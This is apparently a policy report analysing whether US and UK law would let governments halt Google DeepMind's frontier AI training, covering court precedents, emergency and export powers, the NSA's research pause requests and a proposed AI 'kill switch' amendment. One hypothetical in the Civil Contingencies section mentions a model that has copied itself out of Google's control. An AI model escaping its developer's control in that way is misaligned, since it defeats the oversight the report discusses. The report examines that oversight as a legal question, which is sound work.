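Under current law, a court would probably strike down a presidential order to stop all of Google's frontier training. The ruling might take weeks or months, though, and Google would have to obey in the meantime unless a judge suspended the order. Officials may not need an order. In November 2026, Google reportedly stopped one line of AI research because an intelligence agency asked it to.

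### The steel mills case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons, so he told his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman's lawyers argued that the Constitution gave him enough power to do this as president and commander in chief, without relying on a particular statute. The companies sued. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, and he returned the mills.

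Judges still use a framework from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. Jackson thought a president's power depended on what Congress had said about the action, and he described three categories.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | A possible example for Google |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action | Strongest | An export letter that keeps Gemini's weights from foreign staff, if officials follow the statute |
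| Neither authorised nor forbidden it | Uncertain, a "zone of twilight" | An order to stop all training that cites only the president's duty to protect the country |
| Forbidden it, expressly or by implication | Weakest | An IEEPA order against Gemini's answers to foreign users, if those answers count as exempt information |

Jackson put the seizure of the mills in the weakest category. In 1947, Congress had considered letting the government seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it. Google's lawyers would make a similar argument about the halting bills that Congress failed to pass in 2026, but it would be less persuasive, because a bill can expire without anyone voting it down. A judge would more likely find that Congress had been silent about stopping AI training.

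### The tariff ruling

A modern president would almost certainly name a statute, so much of the case would depend on how broadly judges read it. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court read IEEPA, the main emergency economic law, more narrowly than the president wanted. Trump had used it to put tariffs on imports, citing drug trafficking and trade deficits as emergencies. The statute lets a president "regulate" importation but does not mention tariffs, and on 20 February six of the nine justices held that it did not authorise them. The decision ended two sets of tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026).

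The six disagreed about the reason. Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress before it does something of great economic or political importance. He wrote that there was "no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" (quoted in Reason, 2026). Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion, as HULR's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* explains, so it does not bind lower courts. The three liberal justices thought the statute's ordinary meaning was enough to decide the case.

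The ruling would hurt some halt orders more than others. IEEPA lets a president "prohibit" transactions, so a halt order under it would not stretch the statute's wording as the tariffs did. Google would instead argue that no foreign party has an interest in its chips. The Defense Production Act looks more vulnerable to the reasoning in the tariff case, because a president who used its power to "allocate" materials to shut down frontier AI would be claiming a huge new power from a general word written in 1950. An export letter about one company's weights is a smaller step, so judges would be less likely to treat it as a major question.

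### What else Google could argue

Google could argue that a halt violated its freedom of speech. Federal appeals courts held around 2000, in disputes over encryption software, that source code can be a form of expression. The claim would be stronger against an order to close the Gemini app than against an order to stop a training run, because Gemini's answers are easier to describe as speech than its weights are, and users have a right to receive information. The government might still win. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The justices assumed that the law restricted speech but found that national security justified it. However, Congress passed that law specifically for TikTok and has passed nothing similar for Gemini.

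The Constitution also guarantees due process, which usually means notice of the government's reasons and a chance to answer them. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a naval training site in Oregon. Two years later a federal appeals court held that Ralls should have been able to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but it left the order in place. A similar victory would give Google some documents and a hearing, but the halt would remain in force.

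The government must pay for property it takes, so it would owe Google a lot of money if it seized a data centre and ran it. It may owe nothing if it only orders Google to leave the machines idle. In 1942 officials closed most American gold mines to free workers and equipment for mines that produced more useful metals. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court refused them compensation, partly because the government had never taken possession of the mines. This is probably the closest American precedent for a halt order. Even if Google had a good claim to compensation, it would normally get money later rather than permission to resume training.

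### The government's best replies

The government would ask judges to defer to it on national security. Judges cannot easily test a prediction that Gemini's successor will help someone build a biological weapon, and officials could show them classified evidence that Google's lawyers might not be allowed to see. Export law also exempts officials' decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge an agency's decision as unreasonable, so Google would have to argue that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

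Deference helps the government most in disputes about facts, and much less when the question is whether Congress granted the power at all. Truman lost even though he could point to a real war and a real shortage. Roberts, in the part of his opinion with three votes, also rejected the idea that a connection with foreign affairs made the major questions doctrine irrelevant.

The government would also have an advantage if the pause were short. To get a preliminary injunction, which suspends an order while a case continues, Google would have to show that it would probably win and that it would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair later. The judge would also weigh the public interest. Google could argue that it was losing a race with OpenAI and Anthropic and could never recover the lost months. The government could reply that Google saves copies of its training runs and can resume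 them, while nobody can undo the escape of a dangerous model. The government's argument is quite strong for a pause of a few weeks but weakens as the pause gets longer.

### From order to injunction

| Government action | First ruling against it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure of the steel mills, April 1952 | After 3 weeks | Government lost after 8 weeks |
| IEEPA tariffs, from February 2025 | After nearly 4 months | Government lost after more than a year |
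| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under a 2018 procurement law, March 2026 | None | Government won on appeal after nearly 7 months |

In both cases that the government lost, it kept its policy in force during most of the litigation, because judges put the early rulings on hold while it appealed.

Suppose a president ordered Google on a Monday to stop every large training run. Google would probably comply and then sue within two or three days. Wilfully violating an IEEPA order is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. A judge could issue a temporary restraining order that week, which normally lasts up to 14 days. A ruling on a preliminary injunction might follow two to six weeks after the president's order. If Google won, the government would appeal at once and ask the higher court to keep the halt in force. The Supreme Court could settle that request within a few more weeks.

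An order with a weak legal basis might therefore stop training for a few days to a couple of months. If the appeals judges left it in force while they considered the case, it could last most of a year. Google has recently released Gemini models only weeks apart, so even two months would be a long delay. The government can also try again after losing, as Trump did when he announced a new tariff under a different statute on the day of the tariff ruling.

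The government may get what it wants before a judge rules, as it did with the June export controls on Anthropic's models, which it withdrew within weeks. Courts can review only orders that someone challenges, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer to negotiate.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic did sue in another dispute, and the result shows how much the government can do to a company as its customer. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The contract prohibited using Anthropic's model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The following January, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree, but Amodei refused.

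Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant "supply chain risk". Three days later, an official ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Defence contractors could not use Claude for their Pentagon work either.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the department had used two different laws. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation, finding that officials had probably punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. In August a judge there found it unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which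 rested on a 2018 procurement security law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

The Pentagon was trying to make Anthropic allow more uses of its model, so the dispute was not an attempted halt. It is also evidence that losing the government as a customer doesn't stop frontier work, since Anthropic released stronger models and filed for a public share offering while the supply chain risk label was in force. But the ruling gives future officials a means of pressure that has been tested in court. CCIA, a trade association with Google among its members, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. CCIA has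 an interest in the outcome, but its complaint is reasonable, because Anthropic is an American company whose offence was to insist on contract terms that the Pentagon disliked.

### The NSA's request

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the United States, has come closer to stopping research. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Both companies had used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

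The companies answered on 5 December in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also said they were adding safeguards to keep those models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They announced no pause and cited cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

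In a Reuters report published soon afterwards, two unnamed people said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, and that Google's had come almost to a standstill in November (Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026)). Google did not comment. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less certain that every company had complied, and wrote that Google had made the discoveries "to a lesser extent" than the other two. Google may therefore have given up less by pausing.

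If Reuters' sources are right, the US government has already stopped a small part of Google's frontier research without a halt order. Google's other frontier work has continued during the pause. Code-breaking has long concerned the intelligence agencies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the government was right to make such decisions. A request to stop training Gemini would threaten Google's main AI business, so Google would have far more reason to refuse.

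The NSA is also considering stricter rules, although Reuters could not establish whether they would be legally binding. Researchers doing sensitive cryptography work at AI companies might need American security clearances, and the agency might get the first look at important findings. Companies would then have to seek exemptions for their foreign experts or give the work to Americans. This would give Washington another way to exclude Google DeepMind's people in London from a field of research. One source said some foreign cryptographers might even lose access to their own results.

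VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or their developers, so it is unclear whether any was a Gemini model. If the account is accurate, officials have more practical influence over releases than June's voluntary executive order suggests.

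### How exposed Google is

Google would find it hard to ignore a serious request from the federal government, because it needs the government's cooperation in several parts of its business. But none of these dependencies gives officials a direct way to stop a training run.

| Source of pressure | What officials could do | Likely effect on frontier work |
|---|---|---|
| Government contracts | Cancel them, or label Google a supply chain risk | Lost revenue, but training continues |
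| Antitrust cases | Seek harsher remedies, or offer to settle | Slow, and a judge decides |
| Power and permits | Delay federal approvals for new sites and power lines | Slower growth, while existing sites keep running |
| Imported chips | Tax or restrict them on national security grounds | Fewer new TPUs, while Google keeps those it has |

The contracts are small for a company of Google's size. Its July 2025 AI contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, the same as Anthropic's, and Alphabet takes in that much in about four hours. A supply chain label could cost Google much more if defence contractors had to remove its cloud services from their Pentagon work. But the label would also hurt the Pentagon, which has already excluded Claude and agreed in April 2026 to use Google's AI on classified networks.

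The antitrust cases against Google involve more money. Federal judges have found that Google illegally monopolised online search and parts of the advertising technology market. In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta refused in September 2025 to make Google sell Chrome, but he barred exclusive distribution deals, including those for the Gemini app. An administration could offer Google an easier settlement in return for a pause. It could not promise that outcome by itself, because groups of states are also suing and a judge has to approve the remedy.

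The federal government would probably struggle to stop training by cutting off a data centre's electricity. State and local officials issue most of the permits a data centre needs, and utilities supply its power under contract. The energy secretary has emergency powers over electricity, but Congress meant them for grid shortages. An order to cut off a single customer when there is no shortage would probably be challenged in court as quickly as a direct halt order. The federal government can more easily obstruct expansion, such as Google's new site at Cedar Rapids, than close existing campuses.

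Together, these levers could hurt Google if it refused a request. Pichai might well accept a short delay in releasing one model to protect the rest of Google's business. He seems much less likely to end frontier training for a $200 million contract or a better antitrust settlement, unless Google's competitors had to stop too.

### Whether Washington wants to stop anything

The Trump administration has repeatedly refused to slow AI development in general. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the idea. Trump answered the next day that "negative forces" were raising fears about things that would not happen. He told reporters he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026)). He accepted that some regulation might be necessary but gave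 no details.

Two weeks later Pichai and the heads of other leading AI companies signed a one-page accord with Trump at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026)). Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no official can enforce it. The text allows that laws might follow. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force whose stated purpose includes keeping America in the lead (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)).

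The companies have since asked for more. On 30 November Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and suggested that the government should be able to block training. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by six weeks. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that big companies can afford and their smaller rivals cannot. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal there were still no new laws.

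Yet the same administration cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June, persuaded OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and reportedly had three companies pause their cryptography research. It will interfere when officials see a specific threat to national security, especially one that foreign governments could exploit. It has shown no interest in stopping frontier training on the grounds that the technology as a whole might become uncontrollable.

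Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thinks significant safety legislation is unlikely before a major incident. If such an incident involved Gemini, officials would have a specific threat to act on and a better case in court, since a judge could consider damage that had already happened and would not have to rely on the government's forecast.

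## What could the UK government order under existing law?

No British statute in force in December 2026 expressly lets a minister order an AI developer to stop training, and the government has declined to create such a power. The closest substitute is Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which ministers could use in a real emergency to ban frontier AI work inside Britain within hours, for 30 days at a time. Laws on acquisitions, exports, surveillance, personal data and competition would let officials obstruct parts of Google DeepMind's work, but none was written to stop it entirely. Britain has perhaps a third of DeepMind's staff and at most about 3% of Google's AI computing, so most of that computing would continue even if all work in Britain stopped.

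### Control of companies and assets

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (NSI Act) lets ministers review, block or undo a transaction that may threaten national security. It applies only when somebody gains control of a company or an asset. For a company, that usually means passing 25%, 50% or 75% of the shares or votes, or gaining material influence over its policy. For an asset, it means acquiring a right to use it, or direct its use, more than before. Assets include land, equipment, algorithms, source code and trade secrets. Gemini's weights would probably qualify if Google uses them for work in Britain or to serve British customers.

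The Act covers only transactions from 12 November 2020 onwards, so ministers cannot use it to reopen Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind. The 2023 merger with Google Brain is recent enough, but ministers would have to find a transfer of shares or rights that accompanied it, because a change of management is not an acquisition. They must normally act within six months of learning about a transfer and within five years of the transfer.

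If there is a qualifying transaction, ministers can use the NSI Act to issue a call-in notice, which begins a review of 30 working days. They can extend the review by 45 working days, and for longer if the buyer agrees. They can also make an interim order at the start of the review to prevent the parties from undermining it. Interim and final orders can require people to do or not do particular things, or appoint someone to run or supervise an activity. They can cover conduct abroad by British nationals, British companies and anyone who carries on business in the United Kingdom, which very likely includes Google. Breaking an order is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The civil penalty for a company can reach 5% of worldwide turnover, which for Alphabet would be more than $18 billion.

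The first deal that ministers blocked was a licence. The University of Manchester had agreed to let a Chinese company, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, use its designs for vision sensors to develop, make and sell products. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) shows that the order bound both parties from 20 July 2022, the date of the notice. Kwasi Kwarteng, then the business secretary, blocked the licence because the technology had both civilian and military uses, according to Linklaters' *First deal blocked under UK's NSIA*. The university kept the technology and could continue its own research.

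An order like this would do little to halt frontier AI work, because blocking a deal usually leaves both sides where they were before. If ministers stopped DeepMind Technologies Limited from transferring a patent to California, the British company would keep the patent and Google would continue training Gemini.

Ministers can also undo a deal after it has closed. In December 2022 they ordered LetterOne, an investment company with sanctioned Russian shareholders, to sell a small English broadband provider that it had bought almost two years earlier. LetterOne challenged the order and lost in the High Court in 2024. Google could expect British judges to defer to ministers in a similar way if an order against it rested on a real acquisition and a plausible risk.

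Ministers cleared 95.6% of the notifications they reviewed in 2025–26 without further action, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). They made nine final orders that year, only one of which prohibited a deal, according to *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, an article from RUSI, a London defence think tank. The prohibited deal was a joint venture between Versarien, a British graphene company, and a Chinese partner. *UK Blocks Transfer of Graphene Assets on National Security Grounds* (Fearns, Entwisle and Murdoch, 2025) describes it as a plan to develop products for cars and batteries. The government later revoked the order, as its *Acquisition of tangible and intangible assets held by Versarien Plc* (2026) records.

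American buyers are not exempt. RUSI found that 23% of the cases ministers called in during 2025–26 involved buyers with American links. The UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* includes an order on the purchase of Oxford Ionics, a British quantum computing company, by its American competitor IonQ. Another order, in 2025, required Oxford Nanoscience, which also had an American buyer, to keep manufacturing in Britain and supplying from there. A minister who feared that DeepMind was leaving Britain might want a similar condition, but that condition would keep the work going.

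### Would moving DeepMind's assets to America trigger a review?

It might, depending on what Alphabet moved and who gained new rights.

| What Alphabet might do | Could ministers review it? |
|---|---|
| Give the British company's single share to an American subsidiary | Yes, and Alphabet would probably need approval first |
| Transfer British-held patents or code to an American subsidiary | Yes, if the subsidiary gains rights that it lacked |
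| Copy weights from Britain to Iowa | Probably not, if Google may already use them in both places |
| Transfer researchers to Mountain View | No, because nobody acquires a company or asset |
| Buy less research from the British company | No |

The NSI Act can cover moving the share within the group, even though Alphabet would own DeepMind Technologies before and after. Under the Act, a company can count as acquiring a share that it already held indirectly through a subsidiary. Buyers must get approval in advance when the target does certain work in Britain in any of 17 sensitive areas, including AI, and a transfer made without approval is void.

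The government plans to narrow the AI category, but DeepMind would almost certainly remain in it. The government's consultation response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), proposes covering companies that create or modify AI systems and excluding most that only use them.

Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) reports that the government intends to exempt some internal reorganisations from the duty to notify. The March 2026 response did not cover this because the government had not formally consulted on it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Cripps, in *Why that group restructuring might not be as straightforward as you think*, found no timetable and did not expect a blanket exemption. In late September the wider changes were still waiting for secondary legislation. An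 exemption would spare Alphabet from having to notify, but it would not by itself prevent ministers from calling in a reorganisation that worried them.

Some British rights may already be partly American-owned. *Weight Averaged Rewarded Policy Training for Machine Learning Models*, a patent application filed in June 2025, lists DeepMind Technologies and an American company, GDM Holding LLC, as its two owners. This could reflect a transfer, or the two companies may have shared the rights from the start. In accounts signed a month later, DeepMind's directors wrote that they expected no changes in the British company's business. A minister who suspected a transfer could demand documents from both companies.

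The minister would struggle to use such a transfer to justify stopping Gemini. A final order must be necessary and proportionate to the risk from the acquisition. If an American subsidiary took over important patents, the minister could argue that Britain might lose access to the technology, but would find it hard to show that the change of owner had made a training run in Oklahoma dangerous, because Google could have carried out the same run before the transfer.

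### Emergency regulations

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act lets the government make emergency regulations, even if there is no acquisition. These are temporary laws that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do. The king makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if involving the king would cause serious delay.

The Act defines an emergency as any of the following:

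- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare in the United Kingdom, or in one of its nations or regions
- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to the environment there
- war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security

A threat to human welfare must involve at least one harm listed in the Act, such as loss of life, injury, damage to property, or disruption of energy, money, communications or health services. The event may happen abroad.

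A Gemini model disabling hospital computers would plainly be an emergency. A model that had copied itself out of Google's control might also qualify, if ministers could explain what damage it was likely to do. A general fear that the next generation of models will be too powerful would not be enough, because the emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen.

The regulations must also be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some part of the emergency, and the need must be urgent. Ministers can make them only if existing law is too weak or relying on it would risk serious delay, and each measure must be proportionate.

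When these conditions are met, the regulations can prohibit specified activities and stop people from entering or leaving a place. They can also let officials requisition, confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation. Ministers could therefore forbid anyone in Britain to train, test or run a particular model, even by sending instructions to computers abroad. They could also seize the data centre at Waltham Cross and erase any weights there. The ban would apply to all the London researchers, whichever Alphabet company employed them. No other existing British power covers them so completely.

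The regulations expire after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones if the emergency continues. Ministers must lay the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse unless both Houses approve them within the next seven days. Parliament can also amend or cancel them, and a court can quash them. They cannot ban strikes. The maximum prison sentence for an offence under them is three months, so ministers would rely more on physical control of offices and machines than on the threat of punishment.

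The main limit is territorial. Emergency regulations apply in the United Kingdom and certain waters around it. They could stop an engineer in London from restarting a training run in Oklahoma, but a colleague in Mountain View could restart it.

That possibility would also weaken the government's legal case. If Gemini was causing harm in Britain and ministers closed the London office while Google kept serving the same model from America, Google's lawyers could reasonably ask how the closure helped control the emergency. Ministers would have a better answer if the danger came from an experiment that was taking place in London or that only London staff were running, or if the United States was stopping its share of the work at the same time.

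There is little precedent for using Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which ministers did not use even during the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020 they relied on public health law, and Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in less than a week. If officials had a few days in an AI emergency, they might again prefer a new Act, which would last longer than regulations made under Part 2 and be safer from challenge in court.

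### Export controls

British export law could stop the London researchers from sending software and technology to their American colleagues, and US export law could stop transfers in the other direction. Under the Export Control Act 2002, ministers can require a licence before anyone sends listed goods, software or technology out of the country. Emailing a file can count as an export. Some unlisted items also need a licence if the exporter knows or suspects that the recipient will use them for weapons of mass destruction, or for military purposes in certain countries.

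The government added quantum computers and some advanced chip technology to its control lists in April 2024, but not general-purpose AI models. Ministers could add these models by order, without a new Act. They would also have to change the general licence that lets companies send most dual-use items to the United States without asking permission each time.

A new export control could interrupt much of the London office's work on Gemini. A researcher who wrote training code in London would need a licence to send it to an American data centre, and might also need one to discuss a controlled method with someone in California. Researchers in London could still work with each other, whatever their nationality, because British law has no general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule.

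UK export controls cannot stop training in the United States. They apply to what leaves Britain, and Google almost certainly has Gemini's weights and most of its code in America already. Google would still lose new ideas from London until it replaced or moved the researchers.

### Surveillance notices

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers give notices to telecommunications operators, which include Google because it runs services such as Gmail. The best known is the technical capability notice, which led to the dispute over Apple's encryption. It requires an operator to maintain the ability to carry out warrants, for instance by decrypting messages. A senior judge must approve the notice, and the company must normally keep it secret.

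Such a notice cannot stop a training run. With a suitable warrant, it might help investigators to read messages about one.

A national security notice is less specific. It can require an operator in the United Kingdom to take whatever steps a minister considers necessary for national security, if a judge approves. But the Act's examples are about assisting the intelligence services and dealing with emergencies, and a court would probably want much clearer wording before letting a minister use a notice to secretly close a company's main research programme. A minister could more plausibly use one to disconnect a model that was attacking British phone networks.

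### Orders about personal data

Britain's data protection regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data. In urgent cases, the order can take effect after 24 hours. The law covers processing connected with a company's British establishment even if the computers are abroad, so the regulator has a stronger claim to jurisdiction over training runs in America than export officials have. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide turnover.

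The web pages in Gemini's training data inevitably contain information about people in Britain. But the regulator would need to show that Google had broken data protection law, and a model can be dangerous without breaking that law. An order would also apply only to the personal data, so Google could remove the data or use it differently, then continue its work.

DeepMind has been through one such investigation. In 2017 the regulator found that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that detected kidney injury. The regulator made the trust correct its practices but did not make it abandon the app.

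A later case came closer to a halt. In June 2024, at the regulator's request, Meta paused its plan to train AI models on British users' Facebook and Instagram posts. It resumed about three months later, after making it easier for users to object. Meta's other AI training continued throughout, so the regulator delayed its use of one data source but did not stop the development of a model.

### The competition regulator

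The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has more power over Google than over most companies because in October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in general search. The CMA can set rules for how Google runs that business and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking them. The designation included AI Overviews and AI Mode, two search features that use Gemini, but not the Gemini assistant.

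The CMA could make Google change how those features present results or use publishers' articles. It could not order Google to stop training, because its powers exist to protect competition, and removing a leading AI developer would reduce it. It can freeze integration during a merger inquiry, but only if Google is buying or combining with another business.

Ministers would have difficulty using the CMA to make up for lacking a power of their own. Under the NSI Act, they can direct it on national security grounds only in merger cases they have already reviewed. The government has also been encouraging the CMA to intervene less, and RUSI notes that ministers have told it to prioritise investment and growth.

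### How far each power extends

| Law | London staff | DeepMind Technologies Limited | British data centres | Could it stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSI Act | Only through an order about an acquisition | Yes, if its shares or assets change hands | Yes, if a site changes hands | Very unlikely |
| Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, including seizure | In Britain, during an emergency |
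| Export controls | Can block what they send abroad | Can block what it sends abroad | Can keep weights from leaving | No, but could slow it |
| Investigatory Powers Act | No direct power over research | Doubtful, since it sells only research | Can require help with warrants | Almost certainly not |
| Data protection law | Can restrict their use of personal data | Can restrict its use of personal data | Can restrict processing there | Only training that uses the data unlawfully |
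| Competition law | No | Only in a merger or a case about Google's conduct | No | No |

### An Act of Parliament for one company

Parliament could fill these gaps with a new law, which could target a single company. British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They can declare that it conflicts with human rights, but it remains in force unless Parliament or ministers change it.

Parliament has legislated quickly before to let the government take over all or part of a failing company. The Rolls-Royce (Purchase) Act 1971 let the government buy parts of the engine maker within days of its collapse. In February 2008 Parliament took three days to pass the law that ministers used to nationalise Northern Rock, a failing bank. The bank's shareholders received nothing for their shares and later lost their case at the European Court of Human Rights.

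The Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 passed both Houses and became law in one day, Saturday 12 April, after ministers recalled Parliament from its Easter break. It concerned British Steel's works at Scunthorpe, in northern England, which had the last two working blast furnaces in Britain. The owner, a Chinese company called Jingye, said it was losing around £700,000 a day there and was preparing to close the furnaces. Talks about government support broke down, and ministers concluded that Jingye was not buying enough raw material to keep the furnaces running. A blast furnace that goes cold can be extremely difficult and expensive to restart, so ministers could not wait for the normal timetable.

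The Act lets a minister direct how a steel company uses its equipment if the equipment may go out of use and the minister thinks the public interest requires it to keep working. If the company disobeys, or seems likely to, officials can enter the site by force, take control of the equipment and do anything the company could do. Disobeying a direction is a crime that can lead to prison. The Act does not name British Steel, and it left Jingye as the owner, but the government took charge of the Scunthorpe works at once and arranged deliveries of coal and iron ore.

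An equivalent law for AI could let a minister direct any company that does frontier work in Britain. Ministers would not have to prove an emergency or renew the order every 30 days. Parliament could also write the law to cover whoever employs the researchers and operates the computers, not just DeepMind Technologies.

### Why Scunthorpe is an imperfect model

Jingye could not move the furnaces to China, so once officials controlled the site, they had everything they needed to keep making steel. If officials took over Google's London offices, they would get office equipment and perhaps some local copies of the model weights, but training would continue at the company's US campuses.

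Even a law passed in one day would give Google plenty of warning. In the case of the 2025 British Steel law, ministers had negotiated with the company's owner, Jingye, for months, and the recall of Parliament was public before the debate began. Google could copy abroad anything important that existed only in Britain before such a law passed, and no existing export control would clearly forbid that.

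The researchers would take longer to leave. A law could stop them from doing frontier work in Britain, but it could not realistically keep them in the country or make them work for the government. Alphabet would want to keep employing them and could afford to move them abroad. Jingye, by contrast, was trying to get rid of a loss-making business, and the steelworkers wanted the government to save their jobs in the town where they lived.

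A halt would be easier in one respect than the rescue at Scunthorpe. Ministers had to find raw materials, pay wages and keep the workforce on their side to keep steel production going. They could stop research in an office without knowing how to train Gemini, just by closing the office and cutting off its staff's access to Google's computers.

Parliament could try to make the law apply abroad, for example by forbidding any company that does business in Britain to train models above a certain size anywhere in the world. British courts would have to apply that law, but officials still could not enter a building in Iowa to enforce it. The law would work only if Alphabet valued its British business more than continuing to develop Gemini, which seems very unlikely.

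Ministers who wanted to halt the work in Britain would therefore do better to act before announcing a bill. If there was an emergency, they could first make regulations to close the London office, secure any weights at Waltham Cross and forbid staff to send files abroad. They could then recall Parliament to approve the regulations and pass a longer-lasting Act. This would give Google much less time to move what it had in Britain, though it would not affect copies already in America.

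## Why has the UK government declined a power to shut AI systems down?

Ministers refused a shutdown power mainly because they think British officials cannot switch off AI systems that companies build and run abroad. That objection is good for most of the computers behind Gemini but weaker for Google DeepMind's staff, perhaps a third of whom work in Britain. However, the power that MPs proposed would not have covered staff either.

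In 2026, some MPs and peers tried to use the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill to create an AI "kill switch". Ministers resisted, then added narrower AI measures of their own.

### Whom the Cyber Bill regulates

The government introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* (2025). It updates 2018 regulations that set cyber security duties for essential services, such as energy, water and health, and for some online businesses, including cloud computing providers. The Bill extends the regulations to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*. Regulators could also designate a supplier as critical to a sector.

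These companies would have to protect their systems and report serious incidents. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) describes a first notification within 24 hours of discovering an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The Bill is meant to keep hospitals and power stations running, so none of these duties limits how powerful a model may be or how much computing power its developer may use.

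A data centre falls under the Bill if its computers have a rated capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs it solely for its own IT. The lower threshold probably applies to Google's site at Waltham Cross, because the site helps to serve cloud customers. Google has not published the site's capacity, but it announced the site in 2024 as a $1 billion investment, and a data centre that expensive would almost certainly meet either threshold. Google's cloud business is already subject to the 2018 regulations.

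DeepMind's London office doesn't run a data centre, manage a customer's IT or sell cloud services, and selling research to other Alphabet companies doesn't fit any of the Bill's regulated categories. A minister using the Bill would therefore be dealing with Google as an operator of data centres and online services, not with Google DeepMind as a developer of models.

The Bill's strongest power, in Part 4, lets ministers give directions to regulated companies. A minister could use it when a threat to a company's systems endangered national security, if the direction was necessary and proportionate. As introduced, the Bill allowed fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover for disobeying a direction. For Alphabet, the maximum would be more than $36 billion.

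If a model at Waltham Cross were attacking British networks, a minister might well be able to use such a direction to make Google disconnect it. But the power depends on a threat to the security of particular computer systems. A training run going as Google intended would not meet that condition, however dangerous the resulting model might become.

### Alex Sobel's amendment

Alex Sobel, the Labour and Co-operative MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, proposed an amendment to create a more explicit power. Computer Weekly reported that ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, had backed his amendment. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the group worked with him on it. Eleven other MPs sponsored it: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and an independent.

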